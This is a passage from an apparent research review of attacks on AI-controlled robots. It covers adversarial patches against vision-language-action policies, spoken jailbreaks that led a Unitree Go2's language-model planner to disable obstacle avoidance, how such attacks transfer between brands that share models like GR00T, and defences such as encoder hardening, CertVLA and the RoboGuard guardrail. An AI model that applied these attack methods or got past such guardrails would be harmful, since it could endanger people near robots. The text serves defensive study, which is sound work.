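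The system prompt can matter as much as the model. Steinberg and Gal tested a system prompt that told the planner to check spoken warnings against the camera image. With the five most effective phrases, it reduced how often Gemini stopped from 71% to 13% but increased how often InternVL stopped from 45% to 71%. An attacker who tested a phrase on the target's model with a different system prompt could badly misjudge how likely it was to work.

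On all four models, the planted phrases worked less often when the robot received its user's instructions as text than when it received them through the same audio stream as the phrases. For Qwen, the phrases worked 3.0% of the time with text instructions and 12.2% with audio.

Knowing the robot's task helps an attacker choose the words. Burbano and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the system prompt, and their search took keywords from it. To mislead a drone looking for a Santa Cruz police car, for example, they put the department's name on a civilian car. That sign would have no obvious use against a drone searching for something else, even one running the same model.

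The planner also needs a function that can carry out the request. According to Antipov, BT6 found a skill in the Go2's firmware whose name refers to attacking people, and a separate command that turns off obstacle avoidance. On a robot without such functions, a prompt that leads the planner to call them could cause the same harm only if the robot had another way to carry it out.

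## From a shared model to another company's robot

Even if an attack transfers between two models, it may not work on two companies' robots. For one patch or one spoken sentence to affect several brands, five things have to be true:

1. The robots share a model or an ancestor model.
2. The attacker can obtain that model or a close relative.
3. Each maker's changes leave the weakness in place.
4. The attack survives the physical world, including printing, lighting and distance.
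5. Nothing between the model and the motors stops the resulting movement.

The attack works only if all five conditions hold for the same robot. If each condition held for 80% of the robots that met the previous ones, the attack would work on 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of robots. Nobody has measured the actual percentages.

### Robots that run the same model

The clearest case is GR00T, a family of VLAs for humanoid robots that NVIDIA publishes for other companies to fine-tune. *NVIDIA Isaac GR00T N1*, the research page for the first version, describes two-handed household tasks on two humanoids, Fourier's GR-1 and a 1X robot. In NVIDIA's March 2025 launch announcement, 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said his company had fully deployed the model on its NEO Gamma humanoid with very little additional training data.

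In March 2026, NVIDIA announced that five more companies were adopting GR00T models for their industrial humanoids: AGIBOT, Humanoid, LG Electronics, NEURA Robotics and Noble Machines (NVIDIA, 2026). In June, it announced a reference robot for university laboratories that combines Unitree's H2 Plus humanoid with GR00T software and models (NVIDIA, 2026).

Industrial arms may soon share a model too. According to a March 2026 announcement, Skild AI is working with ABB Robotics and Universal Robots to put a "shared intelligence layer" into their machines. Language-model planners are even easier to share. *Robo-Harness K1* (2026) used the same unmodified Gemini 3.7 Flash to control simulated arms from Franka, Universal Robots and KUKA.

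A partnership announcement doesn't prove that a company sells robots running its partner's model. In a version of the 2025 announcement printed by Edge AI Vision, Børnich also says that 1X develops its own models. In January 2026, NVIDIA (2026) said that Franka Robotics, NEURA Robotics and Humanoid were using GR00T to simulate, train and validate new behaviours, but this doesn't establish which model their finished products run. Two robots may also run different versions of a model. Tae and Lee's patches transferred poorly between π0 and π0.5, although the same company made both.

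An attack may not need a shared model. *One Patch, Many Policies* describes patches made on FastWAM, a world action model, which draws on predictions of how a scene will change. In simulation, one of these patches cut π0's average success on LIBERO from 93% to 24%, while a random patch of the same size cut it to 76%. The 52-point difference between the two is far larger than the net effect of any patch made on OpenVLA or PaliGemma and tested on the π models. But two companies' robots might have much less in common than FastWAM and π0, which had both learnt LIBERO's tasks. The researchers also put the patch directly under an object the robot had to move.

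### Getting hold of the model

An attacker can download GR00T N1.6 from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. NVIDIA also published Cosmos Reason 2 there, which belongs to the line of vision-language models that GR00T N1.6 uses for reasoning. It added GR00T to a public library that makes fine-tuning easier, too. The attacker therefore starts with much the same materials as a robot maker. If a robot relies on a commercial language model, the attacker can pay for access to the same model, as Robey and colleagues did when they prepared jailbreaks for the Go2.

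However, the attacker usually downloads the base model, not the version inside the robot. The maker may have fine-tuned that model on private recordings or built its own instead. If the policy runs on a computer inside the robot, a buyer might be able to copy the weights, but the maker could encrypt them.

The attacker also has to know which model to use as a surrogate, since the patches Pang and colleagues made on the wrong ancestor had little effect. A robot maker could keep its choice of model secret, but secrecy conflicts with marketing. NVIDIA names the companies that use GR00T in its announcements, so GR00T is the obvious first surrogate to try against those companies' robots.

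### What each maker changes

A published model rarely runs on a new robot without further work. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) calls the gap between a reusable model and a working robot the "embodiment gap". Closing this gap can weaken an attack in several ways.

Makers choose how many cameras to use and where to put them. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, tested how much this matters by placing a textured ball 6 cm across in the workspace of a simulated ALOHA, a two-armed robot with one overhead camera and one on each wrist. In uncluttered scenes, π0's success rate fell by about 40 percentage points when all three cameras could see the ball, 31 when two could and 19 when only one could. A maker that adds a camera the attacker can't reach could therefore remove much of the effect.

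Robot makers also train on their own data and may change the action format. UADA patches kept nearly all their effect on copies of OpenVLA fine-tuned for other LIBERO suites, but had much less effect on models with different robot training and action heads. Patches made on PaliGemma barely affected π0.5, which descends from it. These results are the best reason to doubt that a weakness in a published model will survive in a company's product. They also suggest that the amount of retraining matters. If 1X really needed very little data to deploy GR00T N1 on NEO Gamma, its version may have stayed close to the published one.

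The robot's body may matter less than it seems. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes a policy that commands gripper movements relative to the camera rather than angles for particular joints. The researchers fine-tuned it only on demonstrations with AgileX arms, then tested it in simulation on arms from ARX, Universal Robots and Franka. These arms differ in appearance, joints, link lengths and reach. However, the tests kept the cameras in the same positions, which real manufacturers would have no reason to do.

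*π0.7* (2026) goes further, transferring tasks to real robots for which the researchers had collected no data on those tasks. If a new robot needs no fine-tuning, its maker may leave the weights unchanged. Better generalisation across bodies would then also make attacks easier to transfer.

Robots from different brands often use planners with the same weights. In *Robo-Harness K1*, only the sensing and control software changed between arms. It supplied the camera views and converted Gemini's general movement commands into commands for each arm's controller. The main obstacle to transferring a jailbreak is more likely to be the system prompt, which a maker can rewrite quickly. In the *POEX* tests, a different system prompt made GPT-4 Turbo refuse most of the harmful requests it had otherwise accepted.

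### How large a patch looks to the camera

Simulated tests often paste a patch onto the camera image at a fixed size. A printed patch looks smaller from farther away. If a square patch of width *s* faces a camera at distance *d*, and the camera takes square images with a viewing angle *θ*, then

share of image = (*s* ÷ (2 × *d* × tan(*θ*/2)))².

The denominator is the width of the scene at that distance. A camera with a 60° field of view captures a square about 1.15 metres wide at a distance of 1 metre. To fill 5% of the image, a patch must be about 26 cm wide (√0.05 × 1.15 metres), which is wider than an upright sheet of A4 paper. The table shows the same patch at other distances. The last column assumes an image 224 pixels wide, the size OpenVLA receives.

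| Distance | Width of scene | Share of image | Width of patch in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.58 m | 20% | 100 |
| 1 m | 1.15 m | 5% | 50 |
| 1.5 m | 1.73 m | 2.2% | 33 |
| 2 m | 2.31 m | 1.25% | 25 |
| 3 m | 3.46 m | 0.6% | 17 |

Lu and colleagues optimised patches 50 pixels wide, which matches the 1-metre row. At 2 metres the same patch covers a quarter as many pixels, so fine detail blurs together. The smallest patch they tested filled 3% of the image and was the weakest. A 26 cm patch fills that share at 1.3 metres. An attacker could print a larger patch, but one that fills 5% of the image from 2 metres away is 52 cm wide and easy to notice.

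The patch also looks smaller at an angle. If it lies on a table and the camera looks down at 30° to the surface, it fills about half as much of the image as it would face-on. At 1 metre, that would be about 2.5% of the image.

Wrist cameras complicate this further because they move. At 20 cm from the table, a camera with the same 60° view covers a square 23 cm wide, so a 26 cm patch would overflow the frame, while a patch about 5 cm wide would fill 5% of it. The ball used by Yang and colleagues, with a 3 cm radius, would also fill about 5% of a wrist image at that distance, but only 0.2% of an overhead image at 1 metre. This may partly explain why it did more damage when only the wrist cameras could see it than when only the overhead camera could. A ball with a 5 cm radius did less damage, which Yang and colleagues attribute to it often moving partly out of frame.

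*One Patch, Many Policies* places a 25 cm patch inside the simulated scene to account for distance, angle and objects blocking the view. The patch's effect varied greatly with its position. The table shows average success over 400 attempts at each position.

| Position of patch | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| Under an object the robot has to use | 49.25% | 24.25% |
| Centre of the table | 75.25% | 50.00% |
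| Lower left of the main view | 86.25% | 72.75% |
| Lower right of the main view | 85.50% | 77.00% |

A random patch under the object left OpenVLA-OFT at 87.5% and π0 at 76.25%. The optimised patch therefore did little more harm in the lower corners than a random patch did under the object. To get the full effect, an attacker would have to reach the robot's workspace and know which object it would handle.

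Someone with that access could also choose which part of the job fails. In six tasks with two objects to move, the researchers put the patch under the second object. Together, the five policies they tested completed the whole task in only 10 of 300 attempts. In 253 of the 290 failures, the robot still moved the first object correctly.

### Physical trials so far

Most of the physical evidence comes from small trials on single robots. In the table, "Comparison" means the result without the optimised attack, or with a simpler attack.

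| Source | Robot | Attack | Attempts | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | UR10e arm | Printed UADA patch | 100 | 43% failed | No random patch |
| Lu and colleagues | Unnamed | UPA-RFAS patch | 9 | All failed | No random patch |
| Yang and colleagues | ALOHA, two arms | Textured ball | Five tasks, trials per task unclear | π0 succeeded in 28.4%, RDT in 17.6% | 60.2% and 43.2% with no ball |
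| *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* | SO-101 arm | Printed patch on the wall | 15 | 8 picked up the attacker's object | 4 of 15 with a simpler attack |
| Robey and colleagues | Unitree Go2 | Spoken RoboPAIR wordings | 35 for each of two sets | All succeeded | 3 of 35 with a direct request |
| Lu, Huang and colleagues | Franka arm and Unitree G1 | Spoken requests with suffixes | 60 on each | 55% and 72% succeeded | None |

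The UR10e trials used one fixed webcam looking over the robot's shoulder, so the patch didn't also have to work in a wrist view. Wang and colleagues didn't change the patch further for the real robot. The main paper mentions three tasks, but its supplement lists four. The failure rate fell from 100% in simulation to 43% on the arm, which gives some idea of how much less effective an attack can become, although the tasks and setting changed too.

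The UPA-RFAS trials repeated three tasks three times each. The robot failed all nine attempts, a result statistically compatible with a true failure rate as low as about 66%. Lu and colleagues describe the test as black-box and say the patch worked in different positions. They don't name the robot or the model it ran, so readers can't tell how closely the attacked model was related to the surrogate.

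On the real ALOHA, the ball had about 82% of the effect it had in simulation, which suggests that printing and lighting needn't ruin an attack. But Yang and colleagues optimised its texture by querying both π0 and RDT, which like π0 refines its movements step by step, so the ball's success on both isn't evidence that the attack transfers to a new model. They also report no trials with a plain ball, so some of the effect could have come from the ball distracting the policies or getting in the way, whatever its texture.

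The SO-101 arm ran a GR00T policy adapted by the StarVLA project. Without a patch, it picked up the correct object in all 15 trials. The attackers had access to the policy and its responses while making the patch, so the experiment shows that a GR00T policy can be vulnerable in the real world, but not that a patch made on NVIDIA's published weights would work on this adapted policy.

Two other papers report results on real robots. *One Patch, Many Policies* reports that its printed patches disrupted a robot's tasks, but the main text gives no success rates. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) made patches using only the opening part of a robot's movement and report lower success on real robots. Their attacker needs to watch the victim start its task, unlike one who prepares everything on a public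 model.

The Go2 jailbreaks are the strongest physical evidence of transfer to a commercial product, although they cover only one brand. Spoken attacks avoid the problems of size and angle that affect printed patches.

### Between the model and the motors

A model's output normally passes through other software before the motors move. Wang and colleagues divide conventional robot safety measures by whether they act before or after a collision. Limits on force and speed, safety zones and software that predicts where people will move all act before one. Other measures detect a collision and make the robot react. These measures were mostly designed for accidents, but a speed limit applies whether a person, a fault or an adversarial patch caused the movement.

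How much these safety measures help depends on the attacker's aim. Limits on speed and force can make a collision less harmful, but an arm that moves slowly to the wrong place still fails its task. If a patch sends the arm into a forbidden zone and the robot stops, an attacker who only wanted to interrupt its work has succeeded. Most of the patches tested on VLAs are untargeted, so they could make the robot fail its task even if every safety measure worked.

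Lu and colleagues suggest that control software may also correct small errors, but this evidently wasn't enough in their own nine attempts. Wang and colleagues observed erratic movements on the UR10e that they considered dangerous, but they don't say whether any speed limit or collision stop intervened.

A safety measure on a robot helps only if the language model planning its actions can't turn it off. The Go2's planner had a function that switched off obstacle avoidance, and when Robey and colleagues made the robot call it, the Go2 would collide with any obstacle in its path. Another maker could use the same language model and leave that function out. The Jackal's planner couldn't turn off the robot's safety measures, but RoboPAIR still succeeded every time, partly because actions such as blocking an emergency exit require only normal driving. Software that checks each command for harmful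 consequences could stop more of these attacks.

### One attack on two brands

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of one unchanged patch or wording on two companies' robots that share a model, with each company's own changes in place. The *POEX* trials on the Franka arm and the Unitree humanoid came closest, but the researchers used the same planner on both. They therefore tested different bodies, but not the system prompts and safety software that two companies would have chosen. Yang and colleagues tested one ball against two models on a single robot.

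*Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie* (2026) tested a different kind of attack on arms from three makers. The researchers altered the shapes that a simulator uses to calculate contact with objects, then trained robot policies on them. The same altered objects reduced average performance by 54 percentage points on a Franka arm and 40 on an OpenArm, and the attack also worked on an AgileX arm. These results show that tampered training materials can affect several brands, but they provide little evidence about weaknesses inherited from a shared model, because the researchers trained each policy from scratch.

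A direct test would use two robots whose makers had separately fine-tuned the same published model, such as GR00T N1.6. Researchers would optimize one adversarial patch against the published weights, place the same print at the same distance from each robot's main camera, and repeat the trials with a random patch. Recording the model's commands as well as the robot's movements would show whether a failed attack had left the commands unchanged or had been stopped by the control software.

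Researchers could study part of the question without a second company's robot. The benchmark in *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* runs one policy on several makers' arms, with the same cameras and objects. Adding the same adversarial patch to every scene would show how much an attack depends on the arm, without differences in training or safety software affecting the result.

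## Defences against attacks that transfer

A maker can defend a robot by changing the base model or its own fine-tuned policy, or by adding software that checks what the policy sees or does. Repairing the base model might protect every robot later built on it, but attackers could also download the repaired model and prepare new patches on it. A defence therefore has to stop both existing patches and adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence and optimises against it.

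### Hardening the vision encoder

Xu and colleagues' embedding disruption patch attack (EDPA) is a grey-box attack on the vision encoder. OpenVLA failed every LIBERO task with EDPA patches made on its own encoder, and 46.7% of tasks with random patches. Patches made on the base model did less damage to the fine-tuned policy, with an average net effect of 28 points on OpenVLA, 15 on OpenVLA-OFT and about 4 on π0.

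To defend against EDPA, Xu and colleagues retrain only the vision encoder. They show it each image with and without a patch and minimise

penalty = (change in the clean image's features)² + (gap between the patched image's features and the original clean ones)².

The first term keeps the encoder's output on clean images close to the original, so the backbone needs no retraining. The second trains the encoder to ignore the patch. The training patches come from every stage of EDPA's optimisation, which is regularly restarted, so the encoder learns to ignore more than one pattern.

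The defence reduced normal performance only slightly, raising OpenVLA's average failure rate without a patch from 25.3% to 26.8%. Random patches became almost harmless, with a failure rate of 27.2%. With EDPA patches, the failure rate was still 65.8% on average and 91.2% on the Long suite, and with UADA patches it was 78.3%. Xu and colleagues don't report an attack re-optimised against the hardened encoder.

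*Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduced a stronger patch, AGSD, which also draws the attention of the policy's action tokens to itself. Under AGSD, OpenVLA failed 96.6% of tasks even with the encoder hardened by Xu and colleagues' method.

Their own defence, SARF, also retrains only the encoder, but adds a penalty when the action tokens attend to different parts of the image than they do in an unattacked copy of the model. With SARF, OpenVLA failed 28.6% of tasks under AGSD and 23.5% without a patch. Most of the protection depended on the attention penalty, without which the failure rate on the Spatial suite rose from 17.0% to 87.5%. On a real PiPER arm, a printed AGSD patch cut average success from 72% to 23%. SARF raised it to 65%, and the earlier defence raised it to 41%.

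The 28.6% result comes from an adaptive attack in which Zhang, Yin and colleagues re-optimised AGSD against the SARF-trained model. But they kept AGSD's original objective, which relies heavily on the attention that SARF was designed to protect. An attacker could target the movement commands instead. Zhang, Yin and colleagues list adaptive attacks by other researchers as future work.

Neither study tests whether the protection survives later fine-tuning. Both teams hardened policies that could already perform LIBERO tasks, whereas a repair to the base model would have to be made before fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues planted a backdoor in parts of the model that fine-tuning barely changes, and it survived fine-tuning. The encoder also changed little in their tests, so hardening might survive too.

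However, a maker's own recordings would normally contain no adversarial patches, so nothing in the fine-tuning would preserve the encoder's resistance to them. A maker who retrains the whole encoder, as OpenVLA's makers did with Prismatic's, could remove much of the protection. Researchers could test whether the protection survives by hardening the published OpenVLA, fine-tuning some copies with LoRA and others in full, and attacking them all with patches made on the hardened public weights. So far, the evidence supports only hardening each policy after its last round of fine-tuning.

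### Shared test patches for each ancestor

Makers could at least share the work of testing. Pang and colleagues propose one collection of patches for each ancestor model, which every maker using that ancestor could run against its policy and reuse in adversarial training. They haven't tested the idea, but it has some support because patches they made on Prismatic harmed both OpenVLA and UniVLA.

A policy that passed such a test could still be vulnerable. π0.5 would have passed, because patches made on PaliGemma barely affected it, yet DRIFT patches made with its own weights stopped it almost completely. Training on the collection could also give false confidence, since an encoder hardened against EDPA was still vulnerable to AGSD. The collection would therefore be more useful for finding vulnerable policies than for certifying that a policy is robust. It should include random patches of the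 same size. It should also include patches made on published VLAs, because UADA patches from OpenVLA harmed π0.5 more than any made on PaliGemma, the model π0.5 was built from.

### Comparing the camera image with the robot's joints

A robot's joint sensors show where its arm is, independently of the camera. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, from November 2026, uses these readings to detect adversarial patches that disturb or imitate the arm. The defence runs alongside the policy and doesn't change its weights. It works even with OpenVLA, which receives no joint readings, because the defence can get them directly from the robot.

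The software first calculates which image tiles should show the robot's wrist, palm and gripper, using the joint readings, the known shapes of these parts and the camera's calibration.

It then estimates where the policy's vision encoder places the robot. Beforehand, the researchers record the encoder's typical features for robot tiles and background tiles in 1,000 clean frames from each LIBERO suite. During a task, each tile gets a score for how much better its features fit the robot than the background. The software converts these scores into shares that add up to 1 and calculates

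discrepancy = √(sum of each tile's share × its squared distance from the nearest expected robot tile).

Suppose 75% of the total lies where the arm should be and 25% lies on a patch eight tiles away. The discrepancy is √(0.25 × 8²), or 4 tiles. If all of it lay where the arm should be, the discrepancy would be zero.

A discrepancy above a fixed threshold raises an alarm. The software then finds the tiles outside the expected robot area that contribute most to the discrepancy and hides them from the encoder one at a time. It stops when the discrepancy falls below the threshold or the number of hidden tiles reaches a limit.

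The researchers tested seven patch attacks on OpenVLA and three on π0. They also tested adding a second robot arm to the image. They optimised the patches only on the Spatial suite and then used them on all four suites, so they mainly measured transfer to new tasks. They made separate patches for π0, so its results don't measure transfer from OpenVLA. The table shows average task success, with 100 attempts per suite.

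| Attack | OpenVLA, no defence | OpenVLA, defence | π0, no defence | π0, defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% | 92.0% | 91.8% |
| VLA-Hijack | 2.0% | 62.3% | 21.3% | 89.3% |
| UPA-RFAS | 0.0% | 63.0% | 76.3% | 91.5% |
| EDPA | 0.3% | 62.0% | 81.5% | 92.3% |
| UADA | 0.0% | 64.3% | – | – |
| Second robot arm | 4.0% | 60.3% | 45.3% | 83.0% |

The defence restored most of the lost success on both models and barely reduced success when there was no attack. The software flagged 97.8% of attacked frames on OpenVLA and 93.8% on π0. It also flagged 1.7% of clean frames on OpenVLA and 0.9% on π0. An attempt lasting 220 frames would trigger about four false alarms on OpenVLA, but hiding a few tiles evidently did little harm.

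The joint readings helped most against the second arm. For comparison, the researchers ran Deep kNN, which flags images whose features differ from those of clean training images. They measured the chance that an attacked frame scores higher than a clean one, where 0.5 is guessing. Deep kNN detected the optimised patches nearly as well as the new defence on OpenVLA and slightly better on π0. It did worse against the second arm, because it uses only the image and a realistic arm looks normal there. It scored 0.78 on OpenVLA and 0.71 on π0, compared with 0.97 and 0.95 for the new defence.

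Pang and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, a monitor that would raise an alarm when tile embeddings drift from their clean values. A working robot has no clean copy of a patched frame, so a real monitor would need to compare the frame with earlier images, much as Deep kNN does. Pang and colleagues also suggest using a separate object detector to check whether the policy has recognised the object named in the instruction.

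In a small test on a real WidowX arm running OpenVLA, the robot put a toy duck in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials without a patch and 5 of 20 with a UPA patch. The defence detected all 20 attacks, and with it the robot succeeded in 16 of the 20 trials.

The researchers also tried an adaptive attack in which the attacker knew the detector and added its discrepancy score to UADA's objective. When the attacker gave the score little weight, the patch worked but remained detectable. Giving the score more weight made the patch harder to detect, but it then did little more harm than random noise. This is encouraging, but the researchers tested only UADA variants, on OpenVLA and the Spatial suite.

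Other attackers might avoid the check altogether. The paper acknowledges that a patch could change how the policy perceives an object without disturbing its view of the robot. The defence might also fail against a patch on the robot itself, because the software never hides tiles where it expects the arm. The tests of patch position start one tile away from the arm, and the researchers didn't test DRIFT patches, which cover the gripper in the wrist camera's view.

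A single fix can't protect every descendant of a model in this case, because each maker would need the feature statistics of its own encoder, the shape of its robot and an accurate camera calibration. The software also reacts when a camera has shifted by a few degrees. That could be useful, but a knocked camera might look like an attack.

### A guarantee for small patches

*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the attacker made the patch. The software covers different parts of the image with overlapping masks, so that at least one mask hides any patch up to a chosen size. Masks 75 pixels wide, placed every 38 pixels, would hide any patch up to 38 pixels wide.

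The software can't identify which mask hides the patch, so it tests masks in pairs. It covers part of the image with one mask and records the policy's planned movement, then adds each possible second mask in turn. If the plan stays nearly the same each time, the robot carries it out. One of those second masks must have hidden the patch, so the accepted plan is close to one that the attacker couldn't influence. This holds for adaptive attackers too, as long as the patch stays within the size limit.

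The guarantee applies to the robot's movement but not to task success, because a policy can fail when part of its view is covered. Under patch attacks on LIBERO, average success with the defence was 94% for both OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, 84% for π0 and 91% for π0.5. Counting only successes in which every decision passed the check, the rates were 83% for OpenVLA, 94% for OpenVLA-OFT, 62% for π0 and 77% for π0.5. OpenVLA first needed extra training on masked images. In ten trials on a real robot with π0.5, a patch cut success from 90% to 40%. The defence raised it to 60%, but only 30% of trials both succeeded and passed every check.

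The main drawback is the computation required. With 64 masks, one of the settings tested, each decision takes at least 66 runs of the policy. The limit on patch size is also hard to enforce on a wrist camera, where even a 5 cm patch can fill much of the image as the arm approaches it. Any maker can use the method on its own policy, but must calibrate it to how much the plan normally changes under each pair of masks.

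### Checking a planner's steps

None of these visual defences stops a planner from obeying a harmful request. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) proposes RoboGuard, which checks a plan before the robot carries it out. RoboGuard sits between the planner and the control software, so it works with different planners.

RoboGuard uses a second language model that never receives the user's request. Its inputs are the maker's safety rules, the robot's list of functions and a map of nearby places and objects. The model turns the general rules into specific ones for the current surroundings. If the map shows a person in a corridor, for example, "do not harm anyone" might become "never drive to that part of the corridor".

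The model writes these rules in temporal logic, a formal language for what must always or never happen. Ordinary software converts the plan into the same form, checks it step by step, and replaces it with a safe plan if it breaks a rule. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that this software always enforces the rules it receives, so remaining failures come from missing or incorrect rules. In some tests, for instance, the model had to identify a hammer as a possible weapon.

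RoboGuard's simulated tests used a GPT-4o planner and the harmful actions from the RoboPAIR study, with 210 trials per attack. RoboPAIR prompts developed against the unguarded planner succeeded 92.3% of the time without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. The guarded planner still completed every safe task. In tests of 35 harmful requests on a real Jackal robot, RoboGuard reduced RoboPAIR's success rate from 100% to zero, and the robot completed all ten safe tasks. Each check required one extra language-model query.

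The adaptive attacks ran RoboPAIR directly against the guarded robot. The success rate was 2.5% when the attacker saw only RoboGuard's inputs and outputs, 2.9% with access to the map, 3.8% with access to the generated rules, and 5.2% with both. These are strong results, but all four attacks changed only the user's request. RoboGuard also relies on an accurate map, which an attacker might corrupt with a misleading object, or with a prompt injection on a sign if the mapping software copies text from signs. Ravichandran and colleagues say the map needs separate safeguards.

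Later systems check for safety at other points. According to *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026), SELP applies temporal logic while the planner is still writing the plan, and VLSA stops a VLA's movements from causing collisions. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes software that calculates which positions an action could lead to and blocks the action if any are unsafe. Like speed and force limits, such checks can prevent some physical harm even if a patch or jailbreak has succeeded against the model.

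RoboGuard did less well in the independent comparison by Wang, Wang and colleagues, which used household tasks and five jailbreak attacks, including the transferred *POEX* suffixes. The table shows how often the intended harm happened, and how long safe tasks took compared with running them without a guardrail.

| Guardrail | What it checks | Harm, all attacks | Harm, transferred suffixes | Time |
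|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.7% | 53.2% | 1.0× |
| AgentSpec | Each action, against fixed rules | 35.6% | 39.1% | 1.0× |
| RoboGuard | The plan, against rules for the scene | 23.9% | 22.8% | 2.8× |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | The request, with a trained classifier | 20.1% | 32.7% | About 1× |
| MADRA | The request, through a debate between language models | 13.4% | 12.7% | 2.7× |
| RoboSafe | Each action, using a language model | 5.8% | 4.4% | 4.5× |

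RoboGuard did not intervene in 82% of the attacks. One likely reason is that its makers had tested it on a wheeled robot using three general rules, while the household tasks included risks of fire, electric shock and poisoning. In a home, danger often depends on how objects are combined, which is harder to express as a list of places to avoid.

Of the defences compared, RoboSafe prevented the most harm, but it also blocked 91% of safe requests, and the robot's success rate on safe tasks fell from 65% to 11%. The original paper, *RoboSafe* (2025), describes the added running time as negligible, but in the comparison, tasks took more than four times as long. When Llama Guard checked only the text, it blocked just 2.7% of safe requests but missed 40% of attacks. When it also checked the camera image, it missed 54%.

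A guardrail could protect robots from several makers even if their planners use different models. But if those makers all used the same language model to write or apply the safety rules, an attack that worked on that model could work on all their robots. Wang, Wang and colleagues didn't test this, and they aimed RoboPAIR's search at the planner rather than the guardrails. Their figures therefore measure protection only against attackers who haven't adapted to the guardrails, and attackers who have could do better.
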